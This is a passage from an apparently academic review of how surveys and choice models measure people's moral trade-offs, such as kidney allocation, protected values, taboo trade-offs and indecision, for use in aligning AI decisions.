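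Researchers can avoid some ambiguity by adding tasks that set a small gap in the apparently dominant attribute against a large gap in everything else. For example, if one option has two extra life-years and the other has three extra dependants, a participant who values a dependant at one life-year will choose the dependants, while one who strictly follows a rule of choosing more years will not. Tasks in which the options tie on the dominant attribute show whether the participant uses the other attributes to break ties or ignores them. Putting the tasks in random order lets researchers check whether a participant followed a rule from the start or adopted it later. Researchers still have to ask participants why they follow a rule, because none of these tests shows the reason.

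### Should researchers delete people who do not trade?

Some health economists have removed such people from their data. The argument is that standard economic theory assumes continuity, meaning that a gain in one attribute can always offset a small enough loss in another. A lexicographic person violates this assumption and has no trade-off rate to include in an average.

In *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, Lancsar and Louviere (2006) warned that answers labelled irrational may express valid preferences. Deleting these answers can bias the sample and leaves less data for estimating the weights. They also cited evidence that random utility theory may be able to account for such answers.

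The kidney example shows the bias. Suppose three participants in ten value a dependant at one life-year, four at five life-years and three at ten. The average rate is 5.3. The first three never let dependants outweigh life-years in their choices, so a dominance count flags them as non-traders. If researchers delete them, the average rises to 7.1, although everyone in the sample was willing to trade. In a survey meant to guide an AI, this would exclude the views of the people who care least about dependants.

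Random utility models are only partly suited to measuring the moral weights of people who decide by rules. As the worked example showed, a weighted sum can predict a rule-follower's choices well within the survey's levels and still assign her a meaningless trade-off rate. It makes more sense to keep rule-followers in the sample, estimate their answers separately and report how many there are. The average trade-off rate should then cover only people who showed in at least some tasks that they trade. Researchers should also say that this average leaves out people whose rates are too extreme for the survey to measure.

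### What people say they do

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* describes a study in which 20 members of the US public chose between kidney patients in three pairs and explained their reasoning. Ten used thresholds or otherwise did not count an attribute in proportion to its size. Seven ignored attributes on which the two patients differed only slightly. When a decision was hard, eight people based it on a single attribute, while four gave each patient points.

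The same pair of patients could lead people to different rules. One patient would gain 10 years of life and had a dependant, and the other would gain 20 years and had none. One participant who found the choice difficult decided by life-years. Another thought the advantages and disadvantages cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longer. A third, P4, put life-years first and then considered dependants, but "only if the first factor is close".

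P4's rule creates a problem that no choice of weights can solve. Suppose that "close" means less than eight years apart, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Life-years gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 2 |

A and B are close, so B wins because of the dependant. B and C are also close, so C wins. But A and C are ten years apart, so A wins. These choices form a circle, and no set of scores can reproduce them, because B would need a higher score than A, C a higher score than B, and A a higher score than C. A more flexible model, such as a neural network that scores each patient, would fail for the same reason. P4 did not say how many years count as close and did not face three such patients, so we cannot tell whether P4 would have chosen in a circle or would have noticed the problem and revised the rule.

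Some participants in the interviews did seem to weigh attributes against each other. One valued time on the waiting list but would overrule it for someone with only a year to live. Another gave three points to one patient and two to the other, then said that dependants and life-years deserved more weight. After the three choices, the interviewers described five ways of deciding, including following if-then rules, going with one's gut, and adding up weights. Many participants said adding up weights came closest to what they did, but when asked about the weights, they could say only which attributes mattered more, not by how much.

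These accounts come from 20 people who had to justify each decision to an interviewer, which may have made them more systematic than usual. Some confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Still, if people can rank attributes but cannot say how much of one they would trade for another, a precise trade-off rate in a fitted model is partly a product of the survey and the formula.

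Keswani and colleagues fitted models to participants' choices and calculated each attribute's share of influence. They compared these shares with the rankings and descriptions they had collected after the last session, and with participants' ratings of how much each attribute had influenced them. They expected people who answered consistently to describe themselves more accurately, but the ratings of the two most consistent groups differed most from the models. These people's choices depended on few attributes, but they rated a larger number as important.

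These participants may not have known how little they used some attributes, but a lexicographic person would give the same result without being mistaken. She can truthfully report that dependants matter to her, even though they affect her choices only when life-years are tied. The measure may also exaggerate the mismatch. On a scale from −3 to 3, nobody can report that one attribute matters 20 times as much as another, so people with a single dominant attribute will appear to misjudge its importance. Rankings avoid this problem, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups when they compared rankings or written descriptions. The evidence that consistent people misdescribe themselves is therefore weak.

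### Models that allow for rules

If people simplify attributes before comparing patients, researchers can try to model the simplification. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) splits each decision into two steps. The model first converts each attribute's value into points, using a curve learned from the person's choices. The curve may rise steadily, level off, jump at a threshold or stay flat if the person ignores the attribute. It may also depend on another attribute, so that life-years count for more when a patient has no dependants. The model then adds up each patient's points and converts the difference between the totals into a choice probability, as a logit model does.

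Cousins and colleagues derived this structure from a few axioms. Swapping the patients' positions should not change the choice. The chances of A beating B and of B beating C should determine the chance of A beating C. And the effect of changing two attributes should follow from the effects of changing each alone, except where the model explicitly lets one attribute affect another. These axioms are weaker than assuming that every attribute counts in proportion to its size, but they still give each patient a single score, which rules out P4's circle. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes violate such axioms, and describe their model as the process a person would ideally follow.

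They tested the model on 55 participants from the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, fitting it to 70% of each person's answers and using it to predict the rest. They also simulated five people who decide by rules. One of them chooses a patient with dependants over one without, compares life-years if both have dependants, and then looks at waiting time.

| Share of choices predicted correctly | First kidney study | Second kidney study | Simulated rule-followers |
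|---|---|---|---|
| two-step model (Cousins and colleagues) | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| ordinary logit model | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

With simulated people, whose rules the researchers knew, the two-step model was four percentage points more accurate than the ordinary logit model. With real people, the two models were about equally accurate. Real participants may rely more on weighing than the simulated ones did. But the result would look much the same if they followed rules, because rules and weighing usually lead to the same choice on randomly drawn pairs. In the earlier example, a weighted sum predicted nearly every choice of a person who decided only by rules.

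The two-step model's main benefit is that it can describe a decision more fully. For one participant, it predicted 78% of choices and the logit model predicted 76%, a difference well within the variation between test runs. In both models, dependants and drinking mattered most and past crimes hardly at all. In the two-step model, the difference between no dependants and one also mattered much more than the difference between one and two, and life-years counted only for patients without dependants. The participant could read this description and object to it. Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand such descriptions or recognise themselves in them.

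The two-step model also fails to capture some rules. It did better than the logit model and the neural network for four of the five simulated people, but not for the one who tallied. Someone who tallies gives one point for an advantage of any size, so three extra dependants count the same as one. The two-step model cannot reproduce this, because the points for going from no dependants to three must equal the sum of the points for each extra dependant. It also cannot distinguish a strict priority from a very large weight. The version Cousins and colleagues tested adds up points in every case, so an algorithm using it could still give the kidney to Patient B in the case with the half-year gap.

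### Evidence that people do weigh

The evidence so far suggests that many people simplify, but not that they cannot weigh one moral value against another. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, using a dilemma that allows compromise. Countries A and B are at war, and A is certain to win. A can keep fighting with conventional weapons, which kills soldiers on both sides, or bomb B's civilians to make B surrender sooner, or combine the two. In one scenario, six million soldiers will die if A bombs nobody, and every million civilians killed saves two million soldiers. Participants chose the combination of deaths that felt morally right to them.

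The 1,745 participants, US adults recruited on Mechanical Turk, each judged 21 such scenarios with different numbers, and did so twice. In one version, the civilians had opposed the war and the army had drafted the soldiers against their will. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

The researchers checked for consistency using the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). When a person chooses an option, she reveals that she considers it at least as good as every other option available to her. Under GARP, if her choices show that she considers x at least as good as y, directly or through a chain of comparisons, then no other choice may show that she considers y better than x.

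Suppose a participant in the scenario above sacrifices three million civilians to save all six million soldiers. She could have spared two million civilians and saved two million soldiers, so she must consider that option no better. In another scenario, sacrificing two million civilians would save all seven million soldiers at risk. If she spares the civilians and lets the soldiers die, she contradicts herself. She treats sparing two million civilians as at least as good as saving seven million soldiers, but in the first scenario she chose to save just six million soldiers rather than spare two million civilians and save two million soldiers.

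With 21 scenarios, a person could violate the axiom up to 152 times, but most participants never did. Simulated people who chose at random typically violated it 61 times. Those who responded to the numbers as participants did on average, but without a consistent ranking, typically violated it 45 times.

| | Civilians supported the war | Neither group willing | Soldiers volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
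| never violated the axiom | 77% | 71% | 78% |
| compromised at least once | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| spared every civilian, every time | 9% | 14% | 36% |
| saved every soldier, every time | 29% | 17% | 10% |
| switched between the two extremes | 5% | 6% | 8% |

Consistency alone does not show that people weigh, because someone who follows a strict rule of always sparing every civilian can never violate the axiom. The compromises are better evidence, because someone who strictly prioritizes either group would not make them. Seventy-one percent of participants compromised in at least one version, and most of those who compromised did so repeatedly. Between 58% and 64% of them, depending on the version, never violated the axiom.

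The same data show how hard it is to identify non-traders. About 21% of participants gave the same extreme answer in all 42 scenarios. Some may have followed a strict rule, but others may have weighed lives and reached the same answer every time. At most seven soldiers could be saved for each civilian killed, so a person who values a civilian as much as ten soldiers would never sacrifice one. A person who values all lives equally would always save every soldier, because bombing saved more people than it killed in every scenario, and her answers would be the same as those of someone who cares only about soldiers.

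### The dispute with Greene

Guzmán and colleagues designed their study to test a theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene. By their account, the theory holds that the thought of harming a bystander sets off an emotional alarm, while people use deliberate reasoning to count the lives saved. Cushman and Greene had suggested that people cannot weigh this alarm against other values, so no compromise will ever feel right. They called this idea speculative and asked for tests.

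The frequent compromises are strong evidence against that idea as a general claim. Guzmán and colleagues also considered whether people had meant to give extreme answers and compromised only by mistake. When they simulated such people, 39% never violated the axiom, compared with 59% of the real participants who compromised in the same version.

A defender of Greene could reply that choosing numbers for a distant war is unlikely to cause the alarm people feel when they imagine pushing someone in front of a trolley. Guzmán and colleagues anticipated this and pointed to the moral outrage over the bombing of civilians in the Second World War. But outrage at real bombing does not show that people react the same way to a table of deaths in millions. The results also fit a narrower version of the theory, in which some people will not accept any harm to civilians. When the soldiers were volunteers,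 36% of participants refused to sacrifice any civilians in any scenario.

The evidence gives less support to Guzmán and colleagues' further conclusion that the mind must be computing the best balance. They argue that no inflexible rule can produce consistent compromises, but a participant who always spared half the civilians and saved half the soldiers would also satisfy the axiom, apart from rounding. This rule could explain some individuals' answers, though not the average answers, because participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

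### Consistent choices without a fixed rate

People who weigh lives against each other may not use a single trade-off rate. If every civilian and every soldier had a fixed weight, one of the extreme options would always score higher than any compromise, except in an exact tie. People who compromise must therefore value a life more when fewer of that group survive. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to the average answers. When neither group was willing, the curve implies that one civilian counted as much as 1.3 soldiers if equal numbers of both survived, and as much as 2.5 if four soldiers survived for every civilian. A study that reported a single rate for this dilemma would describe only one point on the curve.

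The rate also changed with the story. With equal numbers of survivors, one civilian counted the same as 1.0 soldiers if the civilians had supported the war, and the same as 2.1 soldiers if the soldiers had volunteered. 78% of participants gave different answers in their two versions, and most of these people were perfectly consistent within each version. It is reasonable to think that volunteers have accepted a risk that conscripts have not, so these participants were not being careless. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people build a ranking for each situation and discard it afterwards.

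If this is right, someone can pass a strict consistency test in one dilemma and still have no weights that carry over to the next. The test covered two quantities in a fixed format and took about 15 minutes. A kidney survey has five or eight attributes, which gives people more reason to simplify, and they can't compromise when there is only one kidney to allocate. To show that weights carry over, researchers would have to estimate them in one dilemma and predict the same people's choices in another. The war data suggest how large the error could be. Weights estimated from the version with conscripts would value a civilian at 1.3 soldiers if applied to a war fought by volunteers, but participants' answers for that war imply 2.1.

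## Protected values and taboo trade-offs

The participants in the war study traded lives for other lives, but people often react differently when asked to trade lives for money. Someone who would readily allocate a kidney to the patient with more years to gain may refuse to let a rich patient buy one at any price. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) gave that name to values that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. They proposed that such values come from rules about actions. A person with a rule against selling kidneys objects to taking part in the sale, even if the hospital would use the money to save more patients.

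Fiske and Tetlock (1997) observed in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people are offended when asked to put a price on their children, friendships or loyalty to their country. A trade-off is taboo if it sets something sacred, such as a life, against something secular, such as money. It is tragic if both sides are sacred, and routine if both are secular. Selling a place on the kidney waiting list is taboo, deciding which of two patients gets a kidney is tragic, and choosing between a cheaper and a quicker hospital laundry service is routine. The kidney surveys described so far asked about tragic trade-offs, but an AI that advises on a hospital's budget would also face taboo ones, because it would have to weigh lives against money.

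### Signs of a protected value

One sign of a protected value is insensitivity to quantity. Baron and Leshner (2000) report in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that people with a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. This makes sense if they are thinking of a rule, because even a small violation breaks it. They also say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would change nothing.

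Another sign is moral outrage. *The psychology of the unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) divides it into harsh judgments of anyone who would consider the trade, anger and contempt towards them, and support for shunning or punishing them. People also try to reaffirm their values after considering such a trade, which the researchers call moral cleansing. *Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues, 2018) recounts that just reading about taboo trade-offs, such as buying US citizenship, made participants more inclined to volunteer for a good cause. This could be a problem for choice experiments, because a participant who has just traded lives for money might favour lives in the next task to make up for it.

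In the five studies of *Protected Values*, people who resisted a trade-off were also more likely to have reactions such as anger and denial that anyone really has to make it. Lim and Baron found the same pattern among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. Whether people seem insensitive to quantity may depend on how their preferences are measured. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin (2007) used two measures and reproduced the earlier results with only one.

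### Why a protected value is not a very large weight

Suppose Ann would let a species die out for €1 billion and Ben would not for any sum. A survey that offers up to €100 million can't distinguish them, because both always refuse. Researchers could tell them apart by offering more money, or by changing the size or probability of the loss. Ann would want ten times as much for ten species, and she would accept a one-in-a-million risk to one species for anything above €1,000. Ben would refuse all of these offers if he means what he says.

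Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues note that people with protected values seem to act as if they gave those values infinite weight, but doubt that the idea is coherent. If a modeller represented Ben this way, losing ten species would be no worse than losing one, so Ben would have no reason to save the other nine. Any tiny risk to a species would also outweigh every other good. Baron and Leshner point out that averaging a group's answers is a problem too, because a single infinite answer makes the average infinite, whatever everyone else says.

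A rule about actions avoids these difficulties. Ben can obey "never sell a species" and "never sell a kidney" at the same time by selling neither. But such a rule does not fit a model that scores outcomes, because the model links all trade-offs. Suppose a hospital using such a model declines to spend €1 million on a machine that would give one patient ten more years, because it scores those years as worth less than the money. To be consistent, it should also let the next person in line for a kidney buy it for €1 million, even if the patient at the front would gain ten more years from it than the buyer. Many people would accept the decision not to buy the machine but be appalled by the sale of the kidney.

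### How firm are these values?

Baron and Leshner asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or building a dam that threatens fish with extinction. In 57% of cases, the students said that no benefit could justify the action. An interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would. The students thought of one for about half of the actions they had ruled out, but changed only about 10% of their refusals.

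In a later experiment, some participants had to think of such benefits for half of the actions on a list. The share of these actions that they ruled out absolutely fell from 48% to 34%, while the share for the other half hardly changed. But of the 33 benefits that participants found for actions they had ruled out, 20 were of the same kind as the loss. For example, they would let some species die out to save more species, or sacrifice some lives to save others. Admitting a tragic trade-off like this does not show that these people would accept money.

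People's responses to small risks are stronger evidence that they will compromise on protected values. Another 49 participants decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for instance, wipe out a wild plant. Those who said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm still approved it in 43% of cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it in 8%. In a further experiment, participants with protected values were also more willing to accept a smaller amount of harm, although insensitivity to quantity is supposed to be typical of such values.

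Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". They suggest that researchers could ask about small harms, where people do make trade-offs, and extrapolate to larger ones. If someone accepts a one-in-ten-million chance of a death in return for €1, the extrapolated price of a death is €10 million. But they may have treated such a small chance as zero, in which case they have not put a price on a death. Baron and Leshner recognise that people may think this way about probabilities, and leave open whether people would accept the extrapolation.

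Other evidence suggests that some people hold these values firmly. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, gave people environmental decisions and described the outcomes in positive or negative terms. The wording strongly affected participants with few protected values but had no effect on those with strong ones. People may also protect a value in only some trade-offs. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that some people were more willing to sacrifice such a value to prevent a loss than to obtain a gain.

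### A decision that doubled its support when reworded

Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, concluded that people meet taboo trade-offs with outrage but often accept them when someone presents them as routine or tragic. In one of his surveys, described by Chorus and colleagues, a fictional government decides to spend $100 million less than planned on cleaning up a hazardous waste site and to use the money to reduce the deficit and cut taxes. The clean-up will save 200 lives instead of 400. Between 35% and 72% of respondents agreed with the decision, depending on the wording. Support rose strongly when respondents read, for example, that the government had concluded that "morally this is the right thing to do".

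The refusals may be posturing. Refusing has no consequences in a survey and makes respondents look principled, and the official phrase gives them an excuse to accept what they were willing to accept all along. Researchers who believe this should trust the higher figure. Alternatively, the new wording may hide the trade-off by drawing attention away from the money, and people who compared 200 lives with a tax cut would still reject the decision. In that case, the lower figure is the better guide.

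Researchers cannot tell from the two percentages alone which reading is right. They could test this by explaining the exchange to people who had accepted the reworded decision and asking them again. If most gave the same answer, the wording probably had not misled them. Lim and Baron found no sign that protected values result from posturing, but they did not study this survey. The phrase might also have given respondents a good reason to change their minds, if they trusted the government and took its moral judgment as evidence that officials had considered the lives.

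The change is large, whatever the explanation. In the earlier worked example, where a life-year has a weight of 0.10, moving from 35% to 72% is equivalent to adding about 16 life-years to one side, compared with four or nine for the average framing effects described earlier. But even with the most popular wording, 28% of respondents did not agree with the decision.

### Adding a penalty to the model

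Chorus and colleagues built a choice model for people who dislike taboo trade-offs but do not always reject them. It adds one term to the usual weighted sum:

score of a new policy = (weights × changes in attributes) + penalty × T

T is 1 if the policy makes something sacred worse and something secular better than they are now, and 0 otherwise. For example, T is 1 for a policy that cuts taxes but causes more deaths, and 0 for one that raises taxes to prevent deaths. The penalty that applies when T is 1 should be negative.

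They tried the model on 99 Dutch car commuters, who each supported or opposed 16 transport plans, making 1,584 choices. Every plan raised or lowered four things: car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. Nine of the 16 plans involved at least one taboo trade-off. The researchers had hoped to estimate a separate penalty for each kind of taboo trade-off, such as deaths against tax or injuries against travel time, but the data supported only a single penalty.

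That penalty was −0.44 (standard error 0.23), somewhat smaller than the effect of 20 extra minutes of travel a day (−0.57). The evidence for it is borderline, since the penalty is significant at the usual 5% level only in a test that rules out a positive value beforehand. The model's log-likelihood, a measure of fit, improved only from −721.2 to −719.5. Predictions became more accurate for the nine plans with taboo trade-offs and slightly less accurate for the other seven.

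Even this uncertain penalty lowers the trade-off rate. In the ordinary model, preventing one death a year is worth about €48 a year in tax to each car owner. With the penalty, it is worth about €39, because the penalty accounts for part of people's opposition to plans that lead to more deaths.

The fit improved much more when Chorus and colleagues let the penalty differ from person to person. But one of these models implies that the penalty is positive for about a third of people, which would mean they are drawn to taboo trade-offs such as exchanging deaths for tax cuts. That is hard to believe of so many commuters. More likely, the term also captures other ways in which a plan's effects do not simply add up. The researchers did not test ordinary interactions between attributes or ask participants which attributes they considered sacred. Participants also did not rate the taboo tasks as harder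 than comparable ones, which is surprising if these tasks made them uncomfortable.

### What people would pay to save lives

*Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) applied the model to Dutch health care with larger samples. In the first experiment, 708 people each made 14 choices between two insurance policies. Each policy changed the monthly premium and the number of patients who would die because their insurance did not cover a treatment.

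The researchers estimated one penalty for policies that caused deaths and lowered the premium from its current level. They estimated a second for a milder case, in which the policy caused deaths and raised the premium, but by less than the alternative would.

| | Standard model | Model with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| saving 1,000 lives | €1.98 a month | €0.57 a month |
| avoiding the starker taboo trade-off | – | €20.26 a month |
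| avoiding the milder taboo trade-off | – | €9.23 a month |

Here the penalties clearly improved the fit. They also reduced the estimated value of saving 1,000 lives by more than two-thirds, but this does not mean that people care less about lives than the standard model suggests. If a policy would reduce the premium but cause 1,000 more deaths than the alternative, the penalty model implies that an average person would pay €20.83 a month to avoid it (€0.57 for the lives and €20.26 for the taboo), compared with €1.98 in the standard model. The standard model gives the higher figure only when the difference exceeds about 14,000 deaths. An algorithm that used the €0.57 without the penalty would badly understate what people were willing to pay.

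The penalty may not measure discomfort about the trade, though, because every choice in this experiment involved a taboo trade-off by the researchers' definition, which left no other choices to compare. The penalty therefore works much like a fixed bonus for the policy with fewer deaths, no matter how many fewer. Someone who checked which policy killed fewer people but mostly ignored the size of the difference would produce the same result. That pattern could reflect either the insensitivity to quantity that comes with a protected value or a shortcut.

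Smeele and colleagues also sorted respondents into three classes by their choices:

| Class | Share of respondents | Saving 1,000 lives | Avoiding the starker taboo | Avoiding the milder taboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| most sensitive to cost | 17% | €0.17 | €6.84 | no penalty in the model |
| most sensitive to deaths | 31% | €2.98 | €38.29 | €25.13 |
| in between | 52% | €0.43 | €16.91 | €6.10 |

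The class most sensitive to deaths was less religious than the largest class and more likely to believe in an obligation to care for the vulnerable. A strong aversion to trading lives for money therefore does not require religious belief.

The cost-sensitive class has no penalty because the researchers set any positive, statistically significant penalty to zero, on the grounds that it contradicts the theory. They suggest that such results may reflect noise, inattention or people who see little moral importance in the trade-off. That is possible, but the rule kept significant evidence against the theory out of the final class models. A fairer test would report the positive estimates alongside the negative ones.

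The second experiment was about raising insurance premiums to make more donor organs usable. Its 691 respondents chose between two policies that differed in deaths on the waiting list, patients' quality of life after a transplant and the premium. They then chose between that policy and the current one. On average there was no detectable penalty (the estimate was 0.017 in size, with a standard error of 0.048). Smeele and colleagues call the estimate negative but their table shows it as positive, though the sign hardly matters at that size.

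When they sorted these respondents into four classes, only the smallest, with 16% of the sample, had a significant penalty, and only at the 10% level. With four classes, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. In this class, deaths had a detectable effect on choices, but the premium and quality of life did not. The model therefore cannot put a meaningful monetary value on saving lives or avoiding the taboo for these respondents, who may be the ones closest to having a protected value.

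For everyone else, a large enough saving can offset the penalty. If a policy caused 1,000 more deaths than the alternative but was €30 a month cheaper and cut the premium below its current level, the insurance model predicts that about 60% of people would choose it. Someone with a protected value would refuse whether the saving was €30 or €3,000. The model describes reluctance to trade lives for money, but not this absolute refusal.

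### A script that changed the price of a taboo

Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Do we say what we do?*, tested whether people overstate what they would pay when no real money is involved. They used a cheap-talk script, which warns respondents about this tendency before the tasks and asks them to choose as if the costs were real. The 651 respondents saw either no script, the script alone, or the script with a follow-up question. They appear to come from the organ experiment, so this study is not an independent check of its results.

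The script reduced what people would pay to save 100 lives from €3.72 a month to €2.79, or to €2.39 with the follow-up question. It did not noticeably change what they would pay for patients' quality of life. Nor did it change the average amount they would pay to avoid a taboo trade-off, which was close to zero without the script. But that average concealed a difference between religious and non-religious respondents:

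| Monthly payment to avoid a taboo trade-off | No script | Script | Script and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| religious respondents | €3.79 | −€0.57 | €0.70 |
| non-religious respondents | −€2.90 | €1.37 | €2.03 |

Smeele and colleagues conclude that the script made religious respondents consider the cost and left non-religious respondents largely unaffected. Yet the figures derived from the published estimates changed about as much for non-religious respondents, in the opposite direction. If the script simply corrected exaggeration, their payments should not have gone up. Their starting figure is also strange because it is negative, which means that they would pay extra to make a taboo trade-off. The estimates may be too imprecise to support conclusions about either group.

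The effect on the value of lives is clearer. A short text before the tasks lowered that value by a quarter, and the text and a follow-up question together lowered it by more than a third. Without real payments to compare, nobody can say whether the lower figure is closer to what people would actually do. Smeele and colleagues accept this and say the text may have reframed the task instead of correcting a bias.

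### Four ways to code a refusal

Data collectors have to decide what a refusal to trade means before they fit a model, and that decision can change the estimated trade-off rate more than a larger sample would. Suppose a survey asks who should receive a kidney. Patient A would always gain ten more years of life than Patient B, but in some tasks B's family offers the hospital €500,000 or €1 million. Eighty per cent of participants value a life-year at €50,000. The other 20% choose the same way when no money is offered, but always pick A when it is. With the usual weight of 0.10 per life-year, 73% of all participants choose A when the family offers nothing, 60% when it offers €500,000 and 42% when it offers €1 million.

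| How the researcher treats the refusals | Estimated value of a life-year |
|---|---|
| as noise | about €76,000 |
| as a penalty | about €67,000, plus €103,000 for every sale |
| as a constraint | €50,000 for those who trade, no value for the rest |
| as a protest against the question | €50,000 |

A researcher who treats refusals to trade as noise fits one weighted sum to everyone's answers. The refusals make money look less important, which raises the estimated price of a life-year by half, to €76,000. This estimate describes neither the people who trade nor those who refuse, and it would change if the survey offered different amounts of money. An algorithm that used it would give up one life-year for any amount above €76,000.

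With a penalty added, the model reproduces all three percentages exactly, and the algorithm would now trade one life-year for about €170,000. But the good fit is misleading, because nobody in this survey has such a penalty. A fifth of participants refuse absolutely, and the model represents their refusal as a mild reluctance across the whole sample.

It is also unclear whether the algorithm should include the penalty. Chorus and colleagues point out that citizens who have no say over a policy probably do not suffer from a taboo trade-off that somebody else made. A developer could therefore argue for leaving the penalty out when a machine does the choosing if it measures only the discomfort of choosing, but it should stay in if it measures a moral objection to the exchange. In the Dutch insurance data, the figure for the first 1,000 lives is either €0.57 or €20.83, depending on whether the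 penalty is included.

A researcher can treat the refusal as a constraint, estimating the rate from the 80% who trade and reporting separately that 20% will not sell at any price. This describes the imaginary sample correctly, but the developer still has to make a political decision. Banning kidney sales would let a fifth of participants overrule the rest, and setting a price would overrule that fifth. The developer cannot average the two groups' values but could use the median, which is €50,000 here and stays finite as long as fewer than half refuse.

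If the researcher treats the refusal as a protest, she gets the same €50,000, but the figure means something different. She assumes that these participants objected to the survey and would have a price if asked properly, so she sets their answers aside. One common remedy, mentioned by Baron and Leshner, is to replace an open question about price with a yes-or-no question about a specific sum. *What's bad is easy* distinguishes people who exercise a right not to answer from people who can't answer because the question is badly phrased or needlessly complicated. Rewording the question may help the second group. If the researcher mistakes the first group for the second, she deletes a moral view from the data, and the algorithm will sell kidneys as though nobody had objected.

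A few extra questions can help researchers tell these explanations apart. A random mistake should often disappear when they repeat the task, and a penalty should no longer prevent the trade-off when they raise the offer far enough. Chorus and colleagues cite a study of organ donation in which paying donors made people less willing to donate, until the payment became large enough to have the opposite effect. To separate a constraint from a protest, researchers have to ask people why they refused, and perhaps let them decline to choose, because a forced choice records all four kinds of refusal as a vote for Patient A.

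## Forced answers, indecision and views about whole policies

People who accept a question may still be unable to answer it. Some are indifferent because they see nothing that favours either patient, some are torn between strong reasons on both sides, and some want an option the survey does not offer, such as a lottery. A two-option task makes all of them choose a patient, and their answers enter the model like anyone else's.

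The model's estimates depend on how undecided participants choose. If each picks at random, about half choose Patient A, many switch when the task is repeated, and the researcher sees noise. But they may instead all base their choice on the same small detail. Suppose 60 of 100 participants are undecided and the other 40 split evenly. If all 60 choose the patient who drinks slightly less, that patient is chosen 80% of the time. A logit model turns this into a score gap of 1.4, which equals 14 years of life in the earlier worked example.

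### An option to flip a coin

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested what happens when people do not have to choose. They showed 122 people the same 15 pairs of kidney patients, described by age, drinking and child dependants. Sixty participants had to pick a patient, and the other 62 could also flip a coin. The second group used the coin for 30% of its answers.

In all 15 pairs, the same patient won in both groups, so the coin changed only the size of the majorities. On average, the more popular patient received 83% of the votes when participants had to choose. In the group with the coin, that patient received 89% if the researchers dropped the coin flips and 77% if they counted each flip as half a vote for each patient. McElfresh and colleagues found both differences from 83% statistically significant, but their test overstates the certainty because it treats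 one person's 15 answers as if they came from 15 people.

Letting participants flip a coin instead of choosing can greatly change a fitted weight. In the pair with the most coin flips, 35 participants used the coin, 22 chose one patient and 5 chose the other. Participants who weren't offered a coin split 54 to 6.

| How the researcher treats indecision | Share for the more popular patient | Score gap | Equivalent in the worked example |
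|---|---|---|---|
| does not allow it | 90% | 2.2 | 22 life-years |
| drops the coin flips | 81% | 1.5 | 15 life-years |
| counts them as half-votes | 64% | 0.6 | 6 life-years |

McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar pattern for two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants overwhelmingly favoured the patient who drank less when they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option.

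If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who would have used the coin must have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had no coin, so they were not choosing at random. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people are undecided for reasons other than the patients being equivalent. But a weak preference would produce the same result, because someone who thinks one patient is slightly better might use the coin when it is available and still choose that patient when forced.

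A second study compared possible reasons for indecision. It gave each participant 40 random pairs, with 132 people in each group after attention checks. The researchers fitted five models of indecision to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. They left out 26 people who never used the coin.

| People flip a coin when | Participants whose answers this model predicted best |
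|---|---|
| the patients' scores are close | 27% |
| both patients have high scores | 21% |
| the patients' scores are far apart | 10% |
| both patients have low scores | 8% |
| neither patient is better on every attribute | 0% |

A neural network did best for another 28% of participants, but it does not explain why people are undecided. An ordinary logit model did best for 5%. No single explanation covers everyone, and the differences between models were small. The model in which people flip a coin between two appealing patients typically gave a probability of 44% to the answer a participant chose, compared with 41% for the logit model and 33% for guessing.

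McElfresh and colleagues also report that two of these models predicted forced answers better than the logit model, with a typical probability of 63% against 58%. This may be an artefact, because the researchers limited every weight to between −1 and 1, which also limits how confidently a model can predict. The two better models are based on the distance between the scores, and their choice between patients depends on twice that distance, which loosens the limit on confidence. The two models based on high or low scores do not double the distance, and they predicted forced answers no better than the logit model.

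A participant may use the coin to avoid a hard decision or to escape responsibility, but she may also have decided that a lottery is the fairest way to allocate the kidney, in which case she is not undecided.

### Could visitors to the Moral Machine ask for equal treatment?

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose between two crashes, so they could not say directly that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this forced choice made people seem to want unequal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom how to program self-driving cars, with one question for each attribute. About half had to say which group the car should save. The rest could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

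When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% also chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to all eight questions except the one about saving more or fewer people.

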